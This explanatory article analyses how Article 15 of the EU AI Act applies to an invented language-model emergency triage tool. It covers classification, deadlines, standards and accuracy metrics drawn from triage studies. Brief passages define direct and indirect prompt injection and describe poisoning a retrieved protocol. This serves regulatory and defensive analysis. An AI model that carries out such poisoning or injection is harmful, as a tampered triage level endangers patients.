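# Adversarial robustness and prompt injection testing for clinical language models under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

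## Language-model triage and what the AI Act asks of it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It classifies AI systems by risk, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Roughly, accuracy means giving correct answers, robustness means continuing to do so when the input is messy or a part fails, and cybersecurity means withstanding deliberate attacks. Hospital software that helps decide which patients staff see first is high-risk in most of its forms. Developers can now build such software on large language models. These models process documents written by people outside the hospital, so text from outsiders can affect a patient's place in the queue.

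### Triage, language models and an invented tool

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this soon after a patient arrives, based on a short conversation, a few measurements and any papers the patient has brought. The nurse assigns a triage level, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 in two widely used schemes, the Manchester Triage System and the Emergency Severity Index. Patients whose correct level is 1 or 2 are the urgent cases. Under-triage assigns a less urgent level than the correct one, which can leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. Over-triage assigns a more urgent level than the correct one, which can give someone with a sprained ankle the bed and doctor that a heart attack patient needs.

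A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to predict each piece from the ones before it, then trains it further to follow instructions. In use, the model continues a stretch of text called the prompt, which usually holds more than the user typed. The company behind the product puts standing instructions at the top (the system prompt), and the surrounding software adds documents relevant to the case. Retrieval means fetching such documents, for instance a hospital's guideline on chest pain, from a store. It lets the model use current local rules that were not in its training data. The model receives instructions, letters and guidelines as one sequence of text. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model follows them only as a result of training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

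A hypothetical triage tool for an emergency department reads a message the patient typed on a phone, a referral letter from a doctor outside the hospital, and the hospital's protocol for the complaint, which the software retrieves. It gives a nurse a triage level from 1 to 5 and a short reason, and the nurse can accept or change the level. For example, a 61-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since breakfast and that he feels sick. His doctor's letter mentions diabetes and a narrowed coronary artery. The retrieved protocol puts chest pain with known heart disease at level 2. The tool returns level 2 and gives the chest tightness, the known heart disease and the protocol's rule as its reason. The nurse agrees and calls him in.

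Under the Act, the company that puts the invented tool on the market in its own name is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. Article 15 binds the provider, even though the provider writes none of the three texts. The patient writes one, an outside practice writes another, and hospital staff maintain the third, which is the protocol.

### Two routes into the high-risk group

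The invented tool qualifies as high-risk under both routes in Article 6 of the Act. The product-law route, Article 6(1), applies to an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, which include the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). That product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation examines it before anyone may sell it.

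The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software as a product in its own right when the maker places it on the market independently, it has its own intended purpose, and a listed law regulates it directly. This holds even if the maker delivers it as a remote service or as an add-on to software that the hospital already runs. The AI Act builds on the risk class that the sector law assigns and does not separately assess how dangerous a product is.

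For medical software, Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR sets that class. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* summarises the rule as placing software that supplies information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in at least class IIa, on a scale of I, IIa, IIb and III. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that puts a heart attack at level 4 could plausibly lead to either outcome. For the AI Act, however, the boundary between I and IIa is the one that matters. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, that a notified body, the independent assessor, has to sign off devices from roughly class IIa upward, while makers of simple class I devices certify their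 own products and stay outside the high-risk group.

Rule 11 covers software that informs a person's decisions, so it can apply even if the nurse decides and the tool only drafts. Still, the boundary has been unclear in practice. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar dispute over AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft entry for the patient's record. Some assessments held that a scribe might not be a medical device if a doctor reviews and confirms its draft. There is now a push to treat scribes as devices, and even as devices that need a notified body, though much depends on what clinical staff do with the output. The invented tool seems more clearly a device than a scribe does, because it returns a judgement about urgency and the nurse acts on it.

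Describing the purpose more modestly ("it helps us get through the queue faster") would not help the provider much either, at least if the tool shipped as part of a larger device. Under the draft guidelines, a component can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people, and the listed kinds of failure include false negatives. One example is an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency. Saving gas is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

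The other route to high-risk classification depends on the system's use rather than on product law. Article 6(2) makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, and point 5 of that annex covers AI systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that, under the draft guidelines, when several AI systems form one larger system, a single module with an Annex III use makes the whole system high-risk. A general patient-intake product that includes such triage is therefore high-risk as a whole.

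Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The hypothetical tool is unlikely to qualify, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling in EU data protection law includes automated processing that evaluates a person's health.

The Commission's draft addresses tools that fit both routes, in a passage that Eglovitch quotes. Emergency triage systems may be medical devices, and those that meet the conditions of Article 6(1) "will be classified as high-risk pursuant to that provision". On the natural reading, the device route takes precedence, which matters in practice because the two routes have different start dates.

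| | Medical device route | Emergency triage route |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 6(1) and Annex I | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 5 |
| Trigger | A device that needs a notified body, roughly class IIa or higher | Intended use in the triage of emergency patients |
| Who assesses conformity | A notified body, within the device procedure | The provider itself, by internal control |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

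Both dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed. The legislators did not tie them to the availability of technical standards, so a provider should not count on a further extension. A system already on the market before its date falls under the Act only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, a group that may include public hospitals, must eventually comply even without such a change; the Act as published in 2024 gave them until 2 August 2030.

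If the device route takes precedence, the invented tool has until August 2028. A product that did the same job but fell outside device law, or stayed in class I, would come under Annex III instead and face the duties eight months sooner, in December 2027, without an outside examiner. Oddly, the riskier product gets more time, although it also gets the stricter check. This reading is not certain, because Article 6(2) applies "in addition to" Article 6(1) and contains no exemption for devices, and the quoted passage does not mention dates. A provider who prepares for December 2027 will be on time under either reading.

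The general part of the guidelines, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026. It then extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft still matters in the meantime because national authorities will probably start from it.

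### Medical devices after the Omnibus

A maker of AI medical devices has to satisfy both the MDR and the AI Act, which overlap. The MDR already requires makers to develop software in line with the state of the art, including in information security, and to verify and validate it. During the work on the Omnibus, there was considerable pressure to exclude medical devices from the AI Act's direct application. Legal 500 reports that the legislators did not grant the exclusion, which disappointed the device sector. They did give the sector the later deadline, and they empowered the Commission to reduce the overlap through delegated acts (detailed rules that it adopts under a mandate from the legislators). Lölfing told Eglovitch that the Commission can use this power to exempt devices from particular high-risk requirements where the device rules already mandate the same standard.

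How an exclusion would have worked depends on the two sections of Annex I. Medical device law is in Section A. The European Commission explains that the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, including Article 15, apply directly to Section A products. For Section B products, which include cars and aircraft, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for those products. Those rules can include accuracy and robustness duties for cars, but Article 15 itself does not bind the manufacturer.

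A separate reform has reopened the question for medical devices. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* says the Commission published COM(2025) 1023, its proposal to revise the device regulations, on 16 December 2025. Lölfing describes a plan that would make device law the main rulebook. The AI-specific obligations would probably go into rules under the MDR, and manufacturers would address them during ordinary device approval, much as they do in the EU for cars and machinery.

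The European Parliament has moved part of the way toward this. Its public health committee adopted a position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee supports removing duplication between the AI Act and the MDR, and calls on the Commission to propose tailored rules for AI-based devices through delegated acts. The full Parliament expected to vote in its session of 14 to 17 December, before any negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states. At the beginning of December 2026, Article 15 was still due to apply directly to medical devices from August 2028, but it was uncertain whether that would change before then.

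The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11. According to AboutPharma, the class would depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the output carries in managing it. Class I would become the default, covering software that informs care in non-serious situations, while software for serious or critical situations would stay in the higher classes. An emergency triage tool would presumably keep its current class. A tool that sorts routine messages for a family doctor could drop to class I, and would then no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk on that basis. Its provider would still have to check the intended purpose against the word "emergency" in Annex III, because a purpose that extended to emergency triage would make the tool high-risk under that annex. If medical devices moved to Section B, the legislators would also have to decide how that Annex III entry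 applies to tools that are medical devices.

None of this gives providers much reason to wait. Lölfing advises them to provide evidence on the AI-specific points, including robustness, in the MDR documentation instead of running a separate AI Act exercise. The draft guidelines cite Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) of the Act, which let manufacturers include AI-specific risks in the risk and quality management systems they already run. Evidence filed this way will remain mostly useful whichever law ends up requiring it.

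### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The official text of Article 15, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, has five paragraphs. The Omnibus moved the Act's dates but, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, left its core requirements unchanged.

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It doesn't define "appropriate" numerically. Recital 74, one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles, ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The hypothetical triage tool's purpose raises the required level, because an error rate that a hospital could accept when booking skin-clinic appointments may be far too high when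 triaging emergency patients.

The state of the art limits what anyone can demand. Device makers know the phrase from ISO 14971, their risk-management standard, where it refers to what practitioners currently accept as good practice, not necessarily the most advanced technique. Good practice for language models is new and changes fast. A level that was appropriate when the provider compiled its file may no longer be appropriate two years later, and the duty applies throughout the system's lifecycle.

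Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it does not name cybersecurity. Recital 74 refers in this connection to the EU directives on weighing and measuring instruments. Triage tools have no equivalent of the maximum permissible error that the law sets for shop scales. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.

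Paragraph 4 is worded more strongly and requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies within the systems or their surroundings, particularly where they interact with people or other systems. For the invented tool, these could include a scanned letter with a missing page, a retrieval step that fetches the children's protocol for an adult, or a patient who mixes two languages in one message. Providers must take technical and organisational measures. The paragraph mentions redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A simple fail-safe for the invented tool would be to return no level when the letter is unreadable and send the patient to the nurse for ordinary triage.

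A workable reading of "as possible" is that a provider who leaves out a known and practicable safeguard needs a good reason on file. The phrase cannot quite require every safeguard that technology permits, regardless of cost or how many correct answers it spoils, because Article 8 of the Act requires providers to meet all these requirements in light of the intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. No court has tested this reading, since the duty does not apply yet.

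Paragraph 4 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. The invented tool does not learn in use. The rule would apply if the provider let it learn from the levels that nurses accept, because a nurse who accepted a wrong level would be training the tool to repeat it.

Paragraph 5 turns from accident to attack. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of AI-specific attacks and weaknesses:

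- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components that go into training;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 divide failures by cause, but the cause makes no difference to the patient. If the hypothetical tool overlooks a line about heart disease, the man with the tight chest waits just as long whether a bad scan blurred the line or somebody tampered with the letter. The provider, however, has to look for the two problems in different ways, because attackers, unlike scanners, adapt to defences.

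Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, for accuracy or anything else, and names no test. It also does not mention prompt injection, which is text in the input that the model follows as an instruction against the purpose of the system, so whether paragraph 5 covers it has to be argued. The lack of numbers is partly deliberate, because the Act leaves some of them to the provider. Article 9(8) requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. The provider of the invented tool must therefore write down, before testing, how often the tool may miss an urgent case, and then has to defend that figure.

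### Harmonised standards and notified bodies

EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission describes as documents that translate legal requirements into technical specifications. The European standards organisations, here CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Their use is voluntary. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, a product that complies with it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that doubts the product has to prove that it does not conform. For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which count as three separate areas.

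The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, traces the delay in the harmonised standards. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026, one standard had come out, on quality management systems for AI providers, and the rest were still under development. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and it has been cited in the Official Journal.

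Two drafts matter most for Article 15. prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) covers accuracy and robustness. It was still under development in October, and there is no sign that it has been published since. prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, is further along. Its catalogue entry (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) shows that it went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, on 7 May 2026. The target had been August 2025. The entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, and nothing suggests that the standard was finished by early December 2026. Even if it is published on time, the Commission will still have to review it.

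The full draft is available only for purchase, but the introduction, the table of contents and many of the definitions are public. The draft is intended to support Article 15(5), and its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given measure achieves its goal. According to the introduction, ordinary IT security remains necessary but is outside the scope. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. The draft aims for proportionate mitigation, based on evidence and in line with the state of the art, and does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It therefore gives providers more procedure for deciding which measures are "appropriate", but no pass mark.

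The definitions are more useful, because on some points they go beyond the Act. Article 15(5) describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set. The draft also includes poisoning of data used "during inference or retrieval processes", where inference means the model's ordinary operation. An outsider who altered the invented tool's stored chest-pain protocol would be poisoning data under the draft's definition but probably not under the Act's. The draft defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act does. The Act refers to any input designed to cause a mistake, while the draft includes only inputs with a small perturbation, such as faint artificial noise in an image. A whole extra paragraph in a referral letter does not fit that description well. The draft separately defines direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives instructions to the system, and indirect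 prompt injection, in which the attacker plants them in data that the system later processes, such as a document.

According to the table of contents, Clause 10 covers the attacks in Article 15(5) one by one, with headings under each for the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". Clause 10.6, on threats to generative models, including large language models, has no such headings and takes up about one page of a document of more than fifty. Its requirements could still be demanding, but a clause that short will not contain much detail on how to protect a tool that reads letters. Clause 11, on verification and testing, may matter more to the provider of the invented tool. It has headings for the life-cycle events that trigger testing, adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. The public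 parts of the document do not show how strict those criteria are.

Until the standards arrive, much of the judgement on the device route falls to notified bodies. Under Article 43 of the Act, an AI medical device goes through the assessment procedure that the MDR already prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added. The notified body that examines the invented tool as a device would therefore also examine whether its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are appropriate. Without a cited standard there is no presumption of conformity, so the provider has to argue from its own tests that the tool complies, and the notified body has to decide whether the argument holds. Two notified bodies could reasonably differ over the same file. On the Annex III route the provider assesses itself, and the first outsider to read the argument may be a market surveillance authority after something has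 gone wrong. According to the general part of the draft classification guidelines, the Commission will issue further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, which may reduce disagreement.

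## Accuracy and the triage errors that matter

The provider's limit on missed urgent cases has to refer to a particular measure of accuracy, because a tool can do well on one measure and fail badly on another in the same test run.

### One test run, several figures

Suppose the provider runs the tool on 1,000 past cases for which clinicians have agreed on the correct triage level. Of these, 200 are urgent, and the tool places 184 of them at level 1 or 2. The other 800 are non-urgent, and the tool rates 40 of them as urgent. Binary accuracy is the share of cases the tool places on the correct side of the line between levels 2 and 3, which here is (184 + 760) / 1,000, or 94.4%.

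That sounds good, but the tool has sent 16 people who needed a doctor quickly to the waiting room. Other measures make this visible:

- Sensitivity for urgent cases is the number of urgent cases rated urgent, divided by all urgent cases: 184 / 200 = 92%.
- Under-triage of urgent cases is the remainder: 16 / 200 = 8%.
- Over-triage of non-urgent cases is the number of non-urgent cases rated urgent, divided by all non-urgent cases: 40 / 800 = 5%.
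- Exact agreement is the number of cases in which the tool's level equals the correct level, divided by all cases. It needs the full five-level results, and here it cannot exceed 94.4%.

The under-triage rate depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing the same 16 misses by all 1,000 cases gives a rate of 1.6%, which a vendor could truthfully advertise. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI's consumer health service under-triaged in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies. The rate was 9.0% across all 480 responses with a single correct level, according to the paper's supplement.

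Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.11%, but cautions readers to interpret it in light of the case mix, since half of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care. A program that answered "emergency" every time would score 50% on those cases and 20% on the invented tool's 1,000 cases.

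### Weighted kappa and its blind spot

Most triage studies report weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. The usual version squares the distance between levels:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases with correct level $i$ that the tool placed at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected there if the tool assigned levels at random in the same overall proportions. With $k = 5$ levels, an error of one level has a weight of 1/16, an error of two levels has a weight of 4/16, and confusing level 1 with level 5 has a weight of 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

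With two categories, the formula reduces to ordinary kappa. The invented tool rates 22.4% of patients as urgent, while 20% really are, so chance would produce agreement in 0.2 × 0.224 + 0.8 × 0.776 = 66.6% of cases. Kappa is then (0.944 − 0.666) / (1 − 0.666), about 0.83. The table compares this result with those of a hypothetical version of the tool that makes the same number of errors, but more harmful ones, and a program that rates nobody as urgent.

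| | Invented tool | Version with more misses | Nobody rated urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases caught, of 200 | 184 | 160 | 0 |
| Non-urgent cases rated urgent, of 800 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Binary accuracy | 94.4% | 94.4% | 80% |
| Under-triage of urgent cases | 8% | 20% | 100% |
| Over-triage of non-urgent cases | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0 |

The useless program gets a low kappa, although its binary accuracy is misleadingly high. The other two programs have nearly the same kappa, even though one misses two and a half times as many urgent patients as the other. The formula is symmetric, so placing a level 2 patient at level 4 carries the same penalty as placing a level 4 patient at level 2.

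*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. Grok 4.1 reached a weighted kappa of 0.84, which a common scale labels "almost perfect", but under-triaged 11 of 50 high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 reached 0.92 and still under-triaged 4 of 50. A provider can reasonably report kappa alongside under-triage, but shouldn't use kappa as the safety threshold.

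### How much 200 urgent patients can prove

The 200 urgent patients in the test are a sample of those the tool will meet later. Another 200 from the same department might have produced 11 misses, or 22. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and the Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions because it behaves well when errors are rare:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

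With an observed rate $\hat p$ of 0.08, $n$ = 200 and $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 5.0% to 12.6%. Any true miss rate in that range is reasonably compatible with seeing 16 misses in 200. If the provider repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

So a provider who had set a limit of 10% could not yet claim to have met it, because although the observed 8% is below the limit, the upper end of the interval is above it. It seems safer to apply the limit to the upper end, since otherwise a small test could pass by luck more easily than a large one.

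The $n$ in the formula is 200, not 1,000, because the 800 non-urgent cases cannot include a missed emergency. The size of the test therefore depends on how many urgent cases it needs, and these are rare. Four times as many urgent cases with the same miss rate would narrow the interval to about 6.3% to 10.1%, roughly half its current width. If a fifth of patients are urgent, that requires 4,000 cases in total.

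In many departments the share is lower. Wong and Wong (2026) built a database of 3,000 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department for *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*. Levels 1 and 2 together made up 7.1% of it, even though the researchers deliberately included extra cases from the rare levels. At that share, a provider would need more than 11,000 consecutive visits to collect 800 urgent cases. The hospital sees about ten times that many visits a year, so the records exist, but somebody has to establish the correct level for each one. A provider can reduce this work by selecting extra urgent cases. This doesn't bias sensitivity, provided the selection is random within each level, but it distorts overall accuracy, which then needs reweighting to the real mix of triage levels.

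The formula also assumes the cases are independent. ChatGPT Health's 64 emergency responses came from only two clinical scenarios, each in several versions. Treating them as 64 separate emergencies would make the result look far more certain than it is, so Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole vignettes.

### Who decides the correct level

All these figures depend on the reference standard, which sets the "correct" triage level for each patient. Studies base that level on the decision of the nurse or doctor who triaged the patient, the judgment of an expert panel that reviews the case afterwards, or what later happened to the patient.

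The triage level assigned at the time is easy to use as the reference standard because it is already in the record. But this treats the clinician's decision as correct by definition, so a model loses marks for spotting a heart attack the clinician missed, and no model can score better than the staff it might assist.

A panel costs more but allows a fairer test. Wong and Wong asked two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience to review 236 cases independently, using only what was known at triage. A third settled disagreements. The weighted kappa between raters was 0.887, so even experts with the same information did not fully agree. In the ChatGPT Health study, three physicians working from clinical guidelines reached 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, but they still accepted two triage levels for half of the 60 cases.

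How a study scores those open cases can greatly change its result. For 24 of the cases, the physicians accepted both "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and "go to the emergency department". ChatGPT Health's answers fell within that range 99.5% of the time, but it chose the less urgent option in 72.7% of responses. If the panel had accepted only the emergency department, those responses would have counted as under-triage.

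Panels from different places may also disagree. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reused the ChatGPT Health cases and had another physician audit a sample of answers. This physician's choice of triage level fell within the original panel's range for only 6 of 15 disputed answers. The researchers had picked the sample for difficulty, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary cases, but it shows that some of what a benchmark counts as error is disagreement between doctors.

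Using outcomes as the reference avoids the dispute but brings other problems. Wong and Wong sorted 226 patients by how serious their later course was. Of the 130 with a serious course, the nurse's triage had identified 117 (90.0%), and the researchers' best system identified 124 (95.4%). If the nurse's level had been the reference, some of that advantage would have counted as over-triage. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that triage was wrong, since a patient can deteriorate without warning. A patient who is given a high triage level, treated promptly and recovers well can also look in hindsight as if there had been no emergency. The provider of the invented tool would do best to use a panel as the main reference and check it against outcomes, particularly for patients the tool rated non-urgent.

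### Results on written cases and real records

Researchers test triage models on records of real visits or on vignettes, which are short cases written for the test. Vignettes can include rare emergencies, but they are tidier than anything a patient would send. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT Health vignettes give exact symptom durations and the number of inhaler puffs, so their writers had already done much of the triage.

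In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran 60 vignettes they had written in 16 variants each, which produced 960 responses from ChatGPT Health alone, with no clinician involved. The service rated urgency too high in 64.8% of responses to non-urgent cases. It rated urgency too low in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. Of these, 28 concerned one asthma attack, and the other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it missed none in 128 responses.

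OpenAI objected, according to the medical magazine Pulse, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested part of this objection on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the same emergency vignettes in 8 of 48 responses (17%). With free-text answers the rate rose to 50%, but all the responses counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24–48 hour category. The invented tool returns a number, so nobody has to convert prose into a triage level. The effect of wording and answer format on the model itself falls under robustness.

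Results on real records have mostly been weaker. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki and compared their answers with the level the emergency physician had assigned. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 in Instant mode to 0.467 for DeepSeek. On average, every model over-triaged. The models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the scores may be out of date.

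The disagreement between the measures in this study will probably stay relevant longer than the scores. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa as DeepSeek (0.465), yet it matched the physician's exact level in only 43.6% of cases, against DeepSeek's 59.4%. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average signed error, 0.15 of a level, but the worst kappa. Large signed errors can average close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also reports the absolute error.

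Nedos and colleagues also excluded answers in an invalid format. DeepSeek, the model with the highest kappa, had 9.6% of its cases excluded for this reason, the largest share of any model. An emergency department can't exclude a patient because the software returned an unreadable answer, so the provider of the invented tool should report such failures next to the accuracy figures.

How developers instruct a model can matter more than which model they choose. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' triage levels with those assigned by nurses for 16,107 consecutive adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only an approach that led the model through the triage algorithm step by step reached the top of that range.

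Wong and Wong's system is the closest of these to the invented tool, because it retrieves sections of the local triage guideline and similar past cases before it assigns a level. On the 236 real cases, retrieval raised exact agreement with the panel from 54.2% to 80.2% and weighted kappa from 0.801 to 0.902. Wong and Wong also grouped the levels into three bands (1 and 2, 3, and 4 and 5). Across these bands, over-triage fell from 68 patients to 30, while under-triage fell from 4 to 3. Almost all of the improvement was therefore in over-triage, and a difference of one patient is too small to show whether retrieval also prevents missed emergencies.

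Even real records are somewhat tidied, because a nurse or doctor has already decided what to write down. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models written nurse–patient conversations a few turns at a time. Three expert clinicians reached a weighted kappa of 0.887 to 0.929 on the same conversations, and the best model reached 0.295. The invented tool reads a patient's own message and a letter from outside, rather than a finished triage note or a live conversation, so none of these results transfers to it directly. Its provider needs test cases made of the same kinds of text.

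### The model alone and the model with a nurse

All the results above describe a model working alone. The invented tool only advises a nurse, so the error rate that matters to patients is the one that remains after the nurse decides. If nurses notice and correct half of the 16 misses, under-triage falls from 8% to 4%. It stays at 8% if they accept every suggestion, and it could rise if a wrong suggestion leads a nurse to abandon a correct first impression.

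There is much less evidence on this. Nedos and colleagues cite earlier work in which physicians changed their decisions on standard chest pain cases after seeing a model's advice, and they warn that wrong advice can make clinicians perform worse. *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes a more encouraging study by Taylor and colleagues, in which nurses with an AI triage aid moved patients through the department faster and paid more attention to those who needed critical care. However, that aid was not a large language model and did not produce persuasive written reasons.

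Asking current models to state their confidence doesn't reliably show a nurse which answers to check. In the psychiatric study, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so a nurse who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed all 23. Benning and colleagues also found the models systematically overconfident.

### Whether matching human practice is enough

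There is a good case for requiring a triage tool only to match nurses, who also make errors. In Wong and Wong's outcome analysis, ordinary triage failed to identify 10% of the patients who went on to a serious course. If the invented tool missed 8% by the same standard, rejecting it because it was imperfect would leave patients worse off.

It is hard to establish how accurately humans triage. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* cites an accuracy of 59.8% for nurses and 75.7% for KATE, an earlier AI triage tool. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites head-to-head comparisons in which nurses and physicians did better than the software. These results come from different cases and reference standards. A provider who wants to claim parity has to test the tool and the nurses on the same patients, against a reference standard independent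 of both.

Parity on average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Human errors are somewhat scattered, so if one nurse is tired or has never seen a particular rash, a colleague on the next shift may catch the mistake. Copies of the same model share their weaknesses. If the invented tool underrates a certain kind of asthma attack, it does so on every shift in every hospital that uses it, and a patient who gives up waiting and tries the next hospital may get the same answer.

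The ChatGPT Health results follow this pattern, with 28 misses in 32 responses on one asthma scenario and none in 128 on the textbook emergencies. Different products may share the weakness. All 8 misses that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found with the original prompt were on the version of that asthma case without test results. Each of the six models answered that version twice, so at least four missed it at least once.

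This evidence is limited because it rests on one written scenario, and the answer format strongly affected the scores. Each hospital study covered a single department, so its data could not be used to compare errors across sites. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since nurses learn from the same guidelines and work in the same overcrowded departments. One advantage of a shared error is that the provider can correct it everywhere at once after somebody finds it.

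Finding a failure concentrated in one type of complaint requires miss rates for each type. Suppose 15 of the invented tool's 200 urgent patients had asthma and the tool missed 12 of them. Its miss rate would be 80% for asthma patients and about 2% for everyone else, but the overall rate would still be 8%. Fifteen patients are enough to expose a failure that large, because the Wilson interval for the asthma miss rate runs from about 55% to 93%. If the tool had missed none of the 15, the interval would still reach 20%, so the provider would need to collect or write more asthma cases before claiming that the tool handles them safely.

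## Robustness to ordinary variation in the input

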